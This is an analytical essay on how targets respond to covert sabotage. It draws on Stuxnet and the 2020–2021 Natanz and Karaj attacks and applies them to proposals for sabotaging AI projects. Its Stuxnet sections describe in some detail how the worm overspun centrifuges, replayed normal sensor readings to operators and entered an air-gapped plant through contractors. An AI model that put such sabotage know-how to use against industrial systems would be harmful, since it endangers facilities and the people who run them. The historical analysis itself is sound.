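# How targets respond to covert sabotage: hardening, dispersal and acceleration

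## Covert sabotage and the responses open to its target

On 11 April 2021 an explosion destroyed the power supply at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, and damaged underground centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Two days later Deputy Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi announced that Iran would add 1,000 centrifuges at the site and enrich uranium up to 60 percent, the highest level it had ever publicly acknowledged, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2021). Iran thus responded by announcing an expansion of the programme that the attack was presumably meant to slow.

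Covert sabotage is deliberate damage to a programme by a state that does not acknowledge responsibility. The usual argument for it is that it gains time. In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) start from the observation that diplomacy may take months or years to stop a weapons project, and that actions less severe than war can delay it in the meantime.

Sabotage is covert when the attacker does not admit to it, though the target may know that somebody has attacked it. Five days after the Natanz explosion, the Associated Press (2021) reported that Israel was widely suspected and had not claimed the attack. The White House denied any involvement. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, wrote to the UN Secretary-General implicating Israel at length, but withheld "final judgement as to the culprit" until an investigation had finished. In other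 cases the target mistakes sabotage for bad parts or bad luck, and responds only to the fault. An open attack is an acknowledged or unmistakable use of force, such as bombing. Evidence from open attacks applies to covert sabotage only with caution, because a government that has been publicly bombed has less room to play down the damage.

### What a target can do

At a minimum, a target can repair the damage and carry on. It can also harden the programme against further attack through physical protection, better computer security or vetting of staff. Dispersal spreads the work over more sites so that no single attack stops it. Concealment, or "going dark", hides work, sites or progress from rivals and inspectors. These responses can overlap or conflict. A tunnel under a mountain hardens a plant and may also conceal it, whereas a second site protects against a single explosion but gives foreign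 spies another place to look.

Acceleration means working faster or aiming higher than the programme would have without the sabotage. A programme that grows after an attack has not accelerated if it would have grown as much anyway. Iran's statements of April 2021 mixed repair with acceleration. Zarif promised to replace every damaged centrifuge with "more advanced and sophisticated machines".

A target may also slow down or give up. It may stop work to search for the spy or the faulty supplier, lose the confidence of its funders, or decide that the programme is worth more as a bargaining chip. Governments seldom publicise these responses, so defiance is much easier to find in the public record, and a collection of famous cases will probably overrepresent it.

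### Uranium enrichment and inspection

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the lighter isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most power reactors and in uranium bombs. The enrichment level is the percentage of uranium-235, and raising it requires separating two kinds of atom that differ slightly in weight. According to Scientific American, operators feed uranium gas into a centrifuge, a metal cylinder spinning at tens of thousands of revolutions per minute. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the lighter ones stay nearer the centre, where the machine draws them off. One pass achieves very little, so operators repeat the process 10 to 20 times in a series of linked centrifuges called a cascade.

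Power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. Uranium enriched above 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and weapons generally use about 90 percent. The US Department of Energy lists naval reactors, nuclear weapons and some research reactors as the main uses of highly enriched uranium, which is why an announcement of 60 percent enrichment alarms people who would not worry about 5 percent.

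Uranium enriched to 60 percent is also much closer to 90 percent than it sounds. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 5 percent leaves 19 of them. At 60 percent there are two for every three atoms of uranium-235, so the centrifuges have already removed more than 99 percent of the unwanted atoms, though this count is only a rough guide to the work involved. An expert quoted in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026) says that the remaining step is relatively easy and that 60 percent material would already be adequate for a crude weapon. Iran is thought to hold 441 kilograms at that level, according to an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figure given in the primer.

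IAEA inspectors check declared nuclear work and provide much of what outsiders know about programmes like Iran's. Their task is to verify independently that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. They audit a state's accounts of its material, visit sites, and install cameras and tamper-proof seals, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards. A supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol strengthens their powers where it is in force. Inspections can settle a factual question quickly. By 17 April 2021, less than a week after the explosion, inspectors had verified that Iran had begun producing uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to an Iranian envoy's message quoted in World Nuclear News' *Iran begins enriching uranium to 60%*. But routine checks start from what a state has declared,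 so the IAEA has no cameras in a secret plant.

### How an AI project works, and what sabotage could damage

An AI project depends on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines a data centre as a large facility that houses thousands of these chips along with servers and networking equipment. During training, software feeds the model enormous numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the long computation that produces the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first stage, which uses the most compute, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds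 of thousands of chips.

Over that many weeks some chips will fail without any help from a saboteur. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the model at intervals during training, from which they can restart the run. They can also resort to distributed training, which in this context means training one model on chips at several separate sites. (The phrase often refers just to splitting the work among many chips in one building, and that is no protection against an attack on the building.)

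Checkpoints limit how much work an AI project loses to sudden sabotage. If somebody cuts the power an hour after the last checkpoint, and a copy survives, the project loses an hour of training plus the time it takes to restart the chips. Burning down the data centre would destroy little more finished work, though replacing the chips may take far longer. Slow corruption can ruin more of the work. USCC defines data poisoning as the deliberate corruption of training data so that a system performs poorly or behaves incorrectly. If nobody notices it for two months, two months of checkpoints may be worthless. A nuclear programme, by contrast, can't restore a shattered centrifuge from a backup, but it keeps the uranium that the centrifuge has already enriched.

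Much of the interest in sabotaging AI projects comes from a single proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage rivals' projects to deter them from seeking dominance by building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) summarises the threats as running from covert sabotage through overt cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres as a last resort. It also raises the concern that the milder measures could be useless against well-protected projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM is pre-emptive. A state disrupts a project because it looks like an imminent threat, so the scheme requires neither a prior attack to avenge nor proof afterwards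 of who did the damage. They compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear development, so it is reasonable to ask how Iran reacted to sabotage.

### Net delay

Net delay is the time a programme loses to sabotage, minus the time it regains by working faster. Suppose a programme would need W more months to finish if left alone. Sabotage stops it for d months and destroys L months of finished work. Afterwards the programme runs at g times its undisturbed pace.

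Left alone, it would finish in W months. After the sabotage it stands idle for d months, and then has W + L months of work to get through, which at the new pace takes (W + L)/g months. Subtracting the original finishing time gives:

Net delay = d + (W + L)/g − W

If the target never speeds up, this comes to d + L. Setting the net delay to zero gives the break-even speed-up, the pace at which the target finishes exactly when it would have finished anyway:

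g = (W + L)/(W − d)

The numbers below are invented. In every row the sabotage stops work for three months and destroys three months of finished work, so a target that resumed its old pace would finish six months late.

| Months of work left (W) | Break-even speed-up (g) | Net delay if the target works 20 percent faster (g = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.13 | −2.5 months |
| 24 | 1.29 | 1.5 months |
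| 12 | 1.67 | 3.5 months |
| 6 | 3.00 | 4.5 months |
| 4 | 7.00 | 4.8 months |

With two years of work left, a target can cancel the whole delay by working about 29 percent faster. With six months left, it would have to triple its pace, and if the stoppage lasts at least as long as the remaining work would have taken, no speed-up is enough. Early sabotage can even backfire. In the top row, the programme finishes two and a half months sooner than it would have without sabotage. Under MAIM, sabotage would tend to come late, when it is harder to make up for, because the trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja defend is the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They cite projections that superintelligence would follow within months to years.

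Nothing guarantees that g is above 1. Guards, new tunnels and staff vetting take money and people away from the programme's main work. If hardening slowed the programme in the second row to 0.9 of its old pace, the six-month setback would grow to nine months.

A much more detailed model of the same contest, built by Brown and colleagues, suggests how large g can realistically be. In it, a fictional country is making its first uranium bombs, a project of about 200 tasks, many of which cannot begin until others finish. The attacker picks the tasks whose disruption delays the bombs most. The target then sees what the attacker has chosen and replans, and it can pay to shorten some tasks or switch between three enrichment technologies. Undisturbed, the project takes 260 weeks. If the attacker disrupts the best two tasks to target and the target country does not notice, it takes 356 weeks. If the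 country knows exactly what is coming and adapts as well as it can, the project still takes 348 weeks.

The target therefore wins back 8 of the 96 weeks. If all 96 are treated as extra work, that is a speed-up of about 2 percent, when breaking even would have taken 37 percent. This result depends heavily on the starting point. The 260-week schedule is for a country with unlimited resources that is already finishing as fast as it can, so it has almost no room to speed up. A government that had been moving slowly, for lack of money or political interest, would have far more. The costs in the study are also fictitious, and the lengths of the disruptions are assumed. Despite these caveats, I think it is fair to say of any such model that sabotage can speed up a programme only if it was not already working as fast as it could.

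The model also shows why damage differs from delay. In a small example of six tasks, disrupting any one task on the longest chain adds two weeks to the project. A side task has two weeks to spare, so holding it up by two weeks does not delay the project, while holding it up by six delays the project by four. In the formula, d and L must therefore be months lost to the whole programme. Breaking a hall full of centrifuges may cause a long delay or none, depending on whether the rest of the programme was waiting for enrichment.

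### Cause and size

Anyone who wants to learn from a real case has to establish whether the sabotage caused the target's response and whether that response outweighed the setback.

Even when a target expands its programme two days after an attack, the timing alone doesn't show that the attack caused the expansion. The government may have already planned it and used the attack as the occasion to go ahead. The Natanz explosion came one week into indirect talks between Iran and the United States about reviving the 2015 nuclear deal, and the Iranian government described 60 percent enrichment both as a show of technical capacity after the sabotage and as quickly reversible if Washington lifted sanctions, according to Reuters' *Iran says 60% enrichment meant to show nuclear prowess, is reversible* (2021). This suggests that Iran was bargaining as well as retaliating. The cause also affects g, which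 measures speed relative to what the programme would have done without the sabotage. Expansion that would have happened anyway belongs in W, and counting it as a response makes the sabotage look more self-defeating than it was.

The size of a response is hard to compare with the size of the loss because the two often come in different units. At Natanz, Iran lost working centrifuges and responded partly by enriching uranium to a higher level. Comparing the two requires a common measure, such as the time Iran would need to make enough 90 percent enriched uranium for one bomb. Having fewer centrifuges lengthens that time, but a stock of 60 percent enriched uranium shortens it, so the net effect could go either way.

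Some of a target's responses cannot be measured in months of delay. A programme may finish half a year late but by then be under a mountain, or spread across five sites instead of one, where the same attack would no longer work. The formula would give a net delay of six months, but it does not account for the attacker losing the means to cause another six. If the target also conceals its work and inspectors lose access, outsiders can no longer estimate W, the amount of work remaining. They need that estimate to judge whether another attack would come early enough for the target to make up the lost time.

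## How Iran found and repaired the damage from Stuxnet

In the winter of 2009–10, the Natanz plant lost about 1,000 centrifuges, probably to a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) later named Stuxnet. The plant's managers blamed human error, whereas nobody there could have mistaken the 2021 explosion for ordinary wear. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) attributes the worm mainly to the United States and Israel, following reporting by David Sanger and Kim Zetter. IAEA inspectors counted the plant's machines and uranium every few months throughout, so the damage and the recovery can be compared in numbers.

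### Two ways to break a centrifuge

A frequency converter controls the speed of Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, by setting the frequency of the current that reaches the motor. Stuxnet took over the small Siemens computers, called controllers, that run the converters. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reconstruct the attack from code deciphered by the security company Symantec. The worm first drives the motor from its normal 1,064 cycles per second towards 1,410 for 15 minutes. At 1,410, the rotor wall would travel at 443 metres per second, and the aluminium can withstand at most about 440 to 450. The worm then waits 27 days, slows the motor towards two cycles per second for 50 minutes, restores the normal speed, and starts again after another 27 days. The motors may not have had time to reach either extreme,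 but a rotor can also shake itself apart while passing through the speeds at which it resonates.

An older version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, used gas pressure instead. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), by Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, explains how this version probably worked. Every IR-1 centrifuge at Natanz has three fast valves that cut it off from its cascade if it begins to vibrate dangerously. The code shut those valves on 110 of a cascade's 164 centrifuges while uranium gas kept flowing in, which raised the pressure in the other 54. At about five times the normal pressure, the gas came close to solidifying on the spinning wall, where an uneven crust could throw the rotor off balance.

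### Why the operators suspected nothing

Both versions of Stuxnet hid what they were doing. *After Stuxnet* (Van Dine, 2017) reports that before a pressure attack, the code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the control room in a loop. The later version switched off the alarms for changes in speed.

This camouflage worked better because the plant's centrifuges often broke anyway. The IR-1 is based on a European design from around 1970, and Langner (2013) argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Iran never managed to run it reliably. Iran compensated by building centrifuges faster than they broke and by using a protection system that isolated each broken one so the rest of the cascade could keep running. Isolated centrifuges appeared on the control room's screens as grey dots among green ones. Two grey dots are visible in an official press photograph of President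 Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit, so Iranian officials evidently saw no reason to hide them.

Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that up to ten percent of the centrifuges could fail in a year. That would be about 870 of the roughly 8,700 installed. The plant lost slightly more than this ordinary yearly breakage in a few months, which was unusual but not unthinkable. The attack also made short speed changes spread over months, which cause intermittent faults that are harder to diagnose, according to research described in Schneier's *Stuxnet News*.

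Even after outside experts knew about the worm, they struggled to tell whether it or something else had caused the trouble at Natanz. When the plant stopped enriching for several days in November 2010, Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thought it "very likely" that Iran had chronic technical problems, according to Space War's *Stuxnet could add to Iran's enrichment problems*. Langner concedes that the trouble shown in the IAEA's 2009 reports could in theory have had another cause, since nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the worm infected. Albright and colleagues considered a bad batch of parts, but that would not explain why the worst-hit hall took so long to fail. Stuxnet is the most likely cause, though the public evidence is circumstantial.

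### Repair before diagnosis

Iran began to repair the damage months before anyone publicly identified the worm. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, reported that IAEA cameras had recorded workers hauling away many crates of broken equipment. Between late 2009 and the spring of 2010, Iran dismantled more than ten percent of the 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Hundreds of new ones then arrived, although sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment abroad.

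Iran also shut down many cascades and left them off for months. The Institute's update of February 2011, which Seenthis' *#stuxnet files* quotes at length, names this as the main step that probably limited further damage. Stuxnet broke centrifuges by changing the speed of their motors, so it could not damage ones that were switched off. The shutdown would have helped even if nobody at Natanz had heard of the worm, but it also reduced production. In the net-delay formula, Iran accepted a longer stoppage (d) to avoid losing more finished work (L).

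Specialists outside Iran diagnosed the problem. On 12 July 2010 Sergey Ulasen of VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, announced the worm on a security forum, according to the notes to a 2013 article by the political scientist Jon Lindsay. By then it had spread far beyond Natanz. *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011) puts the number of infected computers at more than 60,000, over half of them in Iran. Specialists around the world analysed the code within months, and Iran could use their findings. Foreign companies would not normally give free technical help to a secret weapons programme, and Iran got it only because the worm had also infected so many computers elsewhere.

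On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", and that Iranians had been vigilant enough to catch it before it did any harm. Six days later Reuters reported that Ahmadinejad had admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Albright and colleagues could not establish when Iran had learned that Natanz was under attack.

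The November halt may have been part of the clean-up. On 16 November inspectors found no cascade receiving uranium, but 28 were running again by 22 November. Uskowi on Iran (2010) reported that Salehi denied the worm was responsible. Albright and colleagues thought Iran might have been repairing damage or removing the worm, and Western specialists doubted that Iran had removed every copy.

Much less is public about how Iran reorganised its computer security. Aanonsen cites several scholars who say that the ability to defend against cyberattacks and to launch them became a priority for the Iranian security services. Iran went on to attack the oil company Saudi Aramco, where its malware reached 30,000 workstations. The standard advice would not have been enough to secure Natanz, because the plant's control systems were already disconnected from the internet. Langner, quoted in Schneier's *More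 on Stuxnet* (2013), says the attackers infected contractors, who sooner or later carried the worm inside on laptops and USB sticks. He thinks people who propose the usual remedies of isolation, antivirus software and security patches have misunderstood the attack. To block this route, a plant would have to control what its suppliers and staff bring in, which is slow and expensive.

### What the inspectors counted

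The table covers the plant from before the main attack to well after it. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) here means uranium enriched to about 3.5 percent, and the weights are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Most of the 2010 figures come from Albright, Stricker and Walrond's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010). The February 2011 total comes from BASIC's *Latest IAEA assessment of Iran's nuclear program echoes recent Agency reports* (2011). The 2008 and 2013 figures and the 2009 output come from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

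| Date | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges enriching | LEU output (kg a month) | Total LEU (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | – | – | – | 839 |
| 2009, before the main losses | – | about 4,900 | about 80 | – |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | – | – | – |
| First half of 2010 | – | – | 120 | – |
| August 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 | 116 | 2,803 |
| Early November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | 133 | 3,183 |
| February 2011 | – | – | about 130 | 3,606 |
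| 2013 | – | – | – | 8,271 |

Some entries are calculations. Farwell and Rohozinski give a 23 percent fall in operating centrifuges between mid-2009 and mid-2010, which implies that about 4,900 were operating in mid-2009. The rate for February 2011 averages the 471 kilograms that Iran reported producing since 18 October over 110 days. The last column is best read as cumulative production. The stock on hand was smaller because Iran had already fed 352 kilograms back into centrifuges by September 2010 to make uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent.

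The damage was clearest in one hall, A26. In June 2009, 12 of its 18 cascades were enriching. By August ten were, and by November only six. Operators had disconnected 11 cascades by the end of January 2010, and six of the hall's cascades were still out of action in August 2010.

The damage hardly shows in Iran's total output of low-enriched uranium (LEU). Output rose by about half while the number of working centrifuges fell by nearly a quarter, so each remaining machine was producing almost twice as much as before. Langner's account of the IR-1 centrifuge suggests how this was possible. Iran had been running the machines at low pressure to protect the rotors and getting, at best, half the output the design allowed, so the plant could lose centrifuges without losing production. But between February and August 2010, Iran used more uranium gas per kilogram of LEU than it had in the previous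 three months.

### Setback, slowdown or benefit

Early estimates held that Stuxnet had set Iran's programme back three to five years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the evidence of any impact is circumstantial and that Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran overall. Enrichment performance at Natanz improved year after year, even while the worm was supposedly doing its damage. "Perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate," she writes (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*), but she sees no setback. She adds that the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its facilities, and that Iran could progress quietly while the world believed its programme was in trouble.

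The output column supports her first point, but the column for working centrifuges does not, since more than 1,100 machines dropped out and took over a year to return. By writing "perhaps", she also concedes the point that matters most for net delay, because growth on the previous year does not rule out a delay. Intelligence agencies objected that Stuxnet undoubtedly slowed production, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013). Iran did not have long to make progress quietly, as Warrick's article about the plant's quick recovery appeared seven months after Ulasen's announcement. The claim about security is the most plausible part of her argument, although it shows only that a second worm would have had a harder time.

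The Institute's February 2011 update took a middle position, concluding that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup of LEU", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*. This fits the table best, since the number of installed machines climbed steadily until November 2009 and was slightly lower a year later. The update adds that Iran used some of its limited supply of centrifuges to replace broken ones instead of filling new cascades, a loss the table does not show.

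The Cato Institute quotes Lindsay as concluding that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". Quarterly figures show no dip in total output during the main attack. The description better fits the number of machines enriching, which fell and then recovered. Lindsay could also mean a slowdown relative to the output Iran would otherwise have reached.

If the plant would otherwise have kept its 4,900 machines running, and the worm stopped 1,150 of them for a full year, Iran lost roughly 430 kilograms of LEU, or between three and four months of production, based on the mid-2010 output of about 0.031 kilograms per machine per month. The true loss was smaller if ordinary faults idled some of those machines, and larger if Iran would otherwise have connected the thousands of centrifuges that it had installed but was not using. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in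 *Timing of cyber conflict*, suggest a delay of about six months, on the grounds that the worm damaged a fifth of the working centrifuges and that Iran repaired them within two months. But losing a fifth of a plant for two months reduces output by less than two weeks' production, so the rest of their estimate would have to come from stalled expansion or time spent searching for the fault.

### Reaction or existing plan

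The jump from 80 to 120 kilograms a month was unlikely to be a deliberate response to the cyberattacks, although the Cato Institute reads it that way. Output rose between November 2009 and February 2010, at least five months before Ulasen's announcement, when the plant's managers did not know about the attack and were still blaming human error. They may well have worked harder because so many centrifuges were breaking.

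The other signs of growth have similar problems. Iran was already adding centrifuges before the attack, and it kept installing them in a third hall while those in the second were failing. Physics Today reports that Barzashka observed that Iran reached higher enrichment levels after the worm's discovery than before it. But Iran had been producing uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent since February 2010, officially as fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, so it had decided to enrich to higher levels before the discovery.

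After 2010, when Iran knew what had happened, its total production more than doubled. Trita Parsi, who interviewed Iranian officials, concluded that Iran deliberately expanded its programme to show that coercion would not work without diplomatic concessions. That may be right, but Iran was responding to sanctions and threats of war as well as to Stuxnet. The plant also had 3,600 installed but unused centrifuges in November 2010, so Iran could expand production a great deal just by connecting them. The clearest response to Stuxnet was repair, followed by hardening, and there is little sign that the attack made Iran go faster than it had already intended.

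### Why discovery uses up a cyber weapon

Unlike a bomb, a cyberweapon such as Stuxnet can become less effective once its methods are public. Stuxnet relied on four zero-day exploits, which use software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Once researchers had published the flaws, Microsoft could fix them and antivirus companies could recognise the worm. An attacker must therefore decide whether the current target is worth the risk of losing the weapon for later use.

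Axelrod and Iliev model an attacker's decision to use a weapon now or wait. Each year the attacker knows the current stakes, s, which are its gain from using the weapon now, but knows only how likely each level of stakes is for next year. Stealth, S, is the probability that the weapon will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it. A discount factor, w, makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain now, and V is the long-run value of holding a working weapon.

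An attacker that uses the weapon collects s today and has a chance S of still holding something worth V next year, so the choice is worth s + wSV. Waiting is worth wPV. Using the weapon is better when s + wSV is greater than wPV, which means when the stakes exceed the threshold

T = wV(P − S)

In the paper's simplest example, the stakes are set by the roll of a die, from 1 to 6. With a persistence of 0.8, a stealth of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the weapon is worth 5.77 to an attacker who follows the best policy. The attacker should strike when the stakes exceed a threshold, T, of 0.9 × 5.77 × (0.8 − 0.4), or about 2.1. On a roll of 2, waiting is slightly better, at 4.15 against 4.08 for striking. On a roll of 3, striking is worth 5.08, so the attacker should strike.

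The target's security affects both stealth and persistence, with opposite effects on timing. If the target gets better at detecting attacks in progress, so that stealth falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the weapon's value drops to 4.29 and the threshold rises to 2.7, making the attacker more selective about when to strike. But if regular updates and replaced equipment also make unused weapons stop working, the attacker has less reason to save them. With persistence at 0.4 and stealth at 0.2, the weapon is again less valuable, but the threshold falls below 1, so the attacker should strike on any roll.

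Axelrod and Iliev think that Stuxnet fits the model. It had good stealth, since it escaped detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high, because delay is worth most before a country can build a bomb. They also infer that it had low persistence, because it depended on four separate flaws all staying secret, but evidence they cite weakens that inference. Outsiders independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of browser flaws over three years. If the worm's four flaws were equally obscure and independent of one another, the chance of all four staying secret for a year would have been about 93 percent. Changes at the plant, such as a switch to another brand of converter, could still have made the worm useless. Even if its persistence was high, the high stakes and good stealth are enough to justify early use under the model.

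### Quiet damage and heavy damage

In the model, an attacker has a weapon with a given level of stealth. But the makers of Stuxnet could choose how much damage to cause, and the two versions suggest that they changed their minds.

The pressure version of Stuxnet was designed to do limited damage. The Institute's analysis found that it would probably have destroyed up to about 30 centrifuges in each of six cascades, or 180 of the 2,952 machines in a hall. Natanz lost up to 20 percent of its centrifuges in its first phase. That is close to the share the Institute would expect the attack to destroy within a cascade, but incompetent operation could have caused the same losses. Nobody knows how much this version achieved, and the attackers may have found it hard to tell. It stayed hidden even after someone uploaded a sample to a public virus-checking service in 2007, because no antivirus company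 understood what it was. Symantec did not publish its account of the attack until 2013.

According to the Institute, the speed version destroyed most of the centrifuges in each cascade it hit. Workers then had to remove many machines at once, in front of the IAEA's cameras. The Institute concludes that the attackers wanted more destruction than they could cause through the valves. In a passage reproduced by Quotables (2018), Langner instead takes the later version's ability to spread by itself as a sign that the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant. He also speculates that they had come to treat Natanz as a field experiment and cared less about being caught. The lost route best explains the spreading, because changing the method of damage would not have required it. If so, the way the worm spread contributed to its exposure, as did the amount of damage it caused.

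The threshold model can be extended to the choice between the two styles, using invented numbers. Suppose that the stakes never change and that the attacker strikes every year for as long as the weapon works. A weapon that gains G each time is then worth G/(1 − wS), where S is its stealth and w is the value of next year relative to this one. When w is 0.9, a gentle attack with a gain of 1 and a stealth of 0.8 is worth 3.57, slightly more than the 3.30 for a heavy attack with a gain of 3 and a stealth of 0.1. If the attacker is in a hurry and values next year at half of this one (w = 0.5), the gentle attack is worth 1.67 and the heavy one 3.16. A state that believes its rival is about to succeed will therefore choose heavy damage, even though it will probably be able to inflict it only once.

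*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) makes a broader version of this argument. In cyber operations, an attacker who wants more speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. All three depend on secrecy, Maschmeyer explains in a summary for Lawfare, because a victim who discovers the intrusion can revoke passwords, patch the flaws and delete the malware. His case study is the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, so Stuxnet is a partial test of the argument outside that conflict, and it fits well enough. Its makers planned for years, and when they raised the intensity, they lost control of where the worm went.

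Healey (2022) accepts that these constraints are real but thinks Maschmeyer underrates what attackers could do within them, since they can hit many systems at once and repeated operations add up. States may also have held back because the stakes were not yet high enough. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Natanz partly supports Healey's point about repetition, since the attackers came back with a second version after years of undetected access. But that version also exposed the operation, and it cut a few months of production from a plant that kept growing.

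## How Iran moved work underground and restricted inspectors

In early July 2020 an explosion wrecked the building at Natanz where Iran assembled its advanced centrifuges. The Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center had opened in 2018 after six years of construction, according to Iran Times (2020). Workers there assembled rotors, the spinning part of a centrifuge, and Iran intended to use an annex for motors. *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020) judged the damage to the main hall probably irreparable, based on satellite images from 4 and 5 July. Iranian officials first described a limited fire in a shed under construction, but later admitted significant damage.

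The images suggested a single large detonation at one corner of the building. Albright's institute could not exclude an accident, or a cyberattack that caused a gas leak, because a gas pipe enters the building near the centre of the blast. Israeli officials rejected talk of a coordinated campaign but did not deny involvement in this explosion, according to The Iran Primer. The Iranian government concluded that the explosion was enemy sabotage and responded on that basis.

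### A hall inside a mountain

In September 2020 Salehi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said that Iran had begun building a larger and more modern hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*. The site, Pickaxe Mountain, is about two kilometres south of the enrichment plant. Analysts at the *New York Times* later spotted new tunnel entrances under a ridge there, according to Deccan Herald's *Iran is moving key facility at nuclear site underground satellite images show*. The defence intelligence company Janes (2021) found that construction moved quickly after the explosion but showed signs of slowing by March 2021.

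The hall is apparently still unfinished. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, compared six years of radar images of the site. Its report, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), describes heavy construction until April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and then more activity on the roads than at any earlier time. In July 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security thought that the site was not yet operational, and that Iran might no longer plan a large assembly plant there. More than six years after its loss, the original building, which took six years to put up, has no known replacement in the mountain.

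Iran didn't wait for a new assembly hall before installing more advanced centrifuges. Albright and colleagues had called the explosion a major setback to their mass deployment "for years to come". But by April 2025 Iran had deployed about 6,000 of them within a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex*. It must have been assembling them somewhere else. The forecast may have held for the first three or four years. After that, the lack of a hall no longer kept Iran from installing thousands of machines, so the years spent digging can't be counted as years of delay to the programme.

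The IAEA knows little about what is inside Pickaxe Mountain. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, but Iran stopped applying this rule on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The original rule normally requires the design 180 days before nuclear material arrives, and a hall used only to assemble centrifuges would never receive any. CSIS says the agency has asked for information about the site and access to it, and that Iran has reportedly never responded.

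### The Karaj workshop and its cameras

An attack hit a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, on 23 June 2021. The attackers reportedly used a drone (The Times of Israel, *IAEA says its equipment in Iran was damaged in blast*), and Iran blamed Israel. More is public about the damage to four IAEA cameras than about the damage to the workshop's machinery.

Inspectors had been unable to visit the Karaj workshop since February 2021, when Iran cut back inspections under a law its parliament had passed the previous December. Cameras there kept recording under a special arrangement. Iran held the footage and would hand it over if the parties restored the 2015 nuclear deal, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* explains. Without the footage, the IAEA could not see what the workshop was making.

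After the attack Iran took down all four cameras, and on 4 September it let inspectors look at them. One was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two seemed intact, according to an IAEA report seen by Bloomberg (2021), but the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. An Iranian official said that the attack had destroyed the camera's memory, according to Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021), but outsiders have no way to check this.

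Iran then refused to accept replacement cameras. In a letter of 28 October, it denied any legal obligation to do so and said it was investigating whether "terrorists" had used the agency's cameras to mount the attack. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, categorically rejected the suggestion. The agency had not received the footage since February, so a leak would have required old pictures or a tampered camera. Still, Iran had lost a workshop and had reason to wonder who knew its layout, so it may have held the suspicion sincerely as well as finding it useful.

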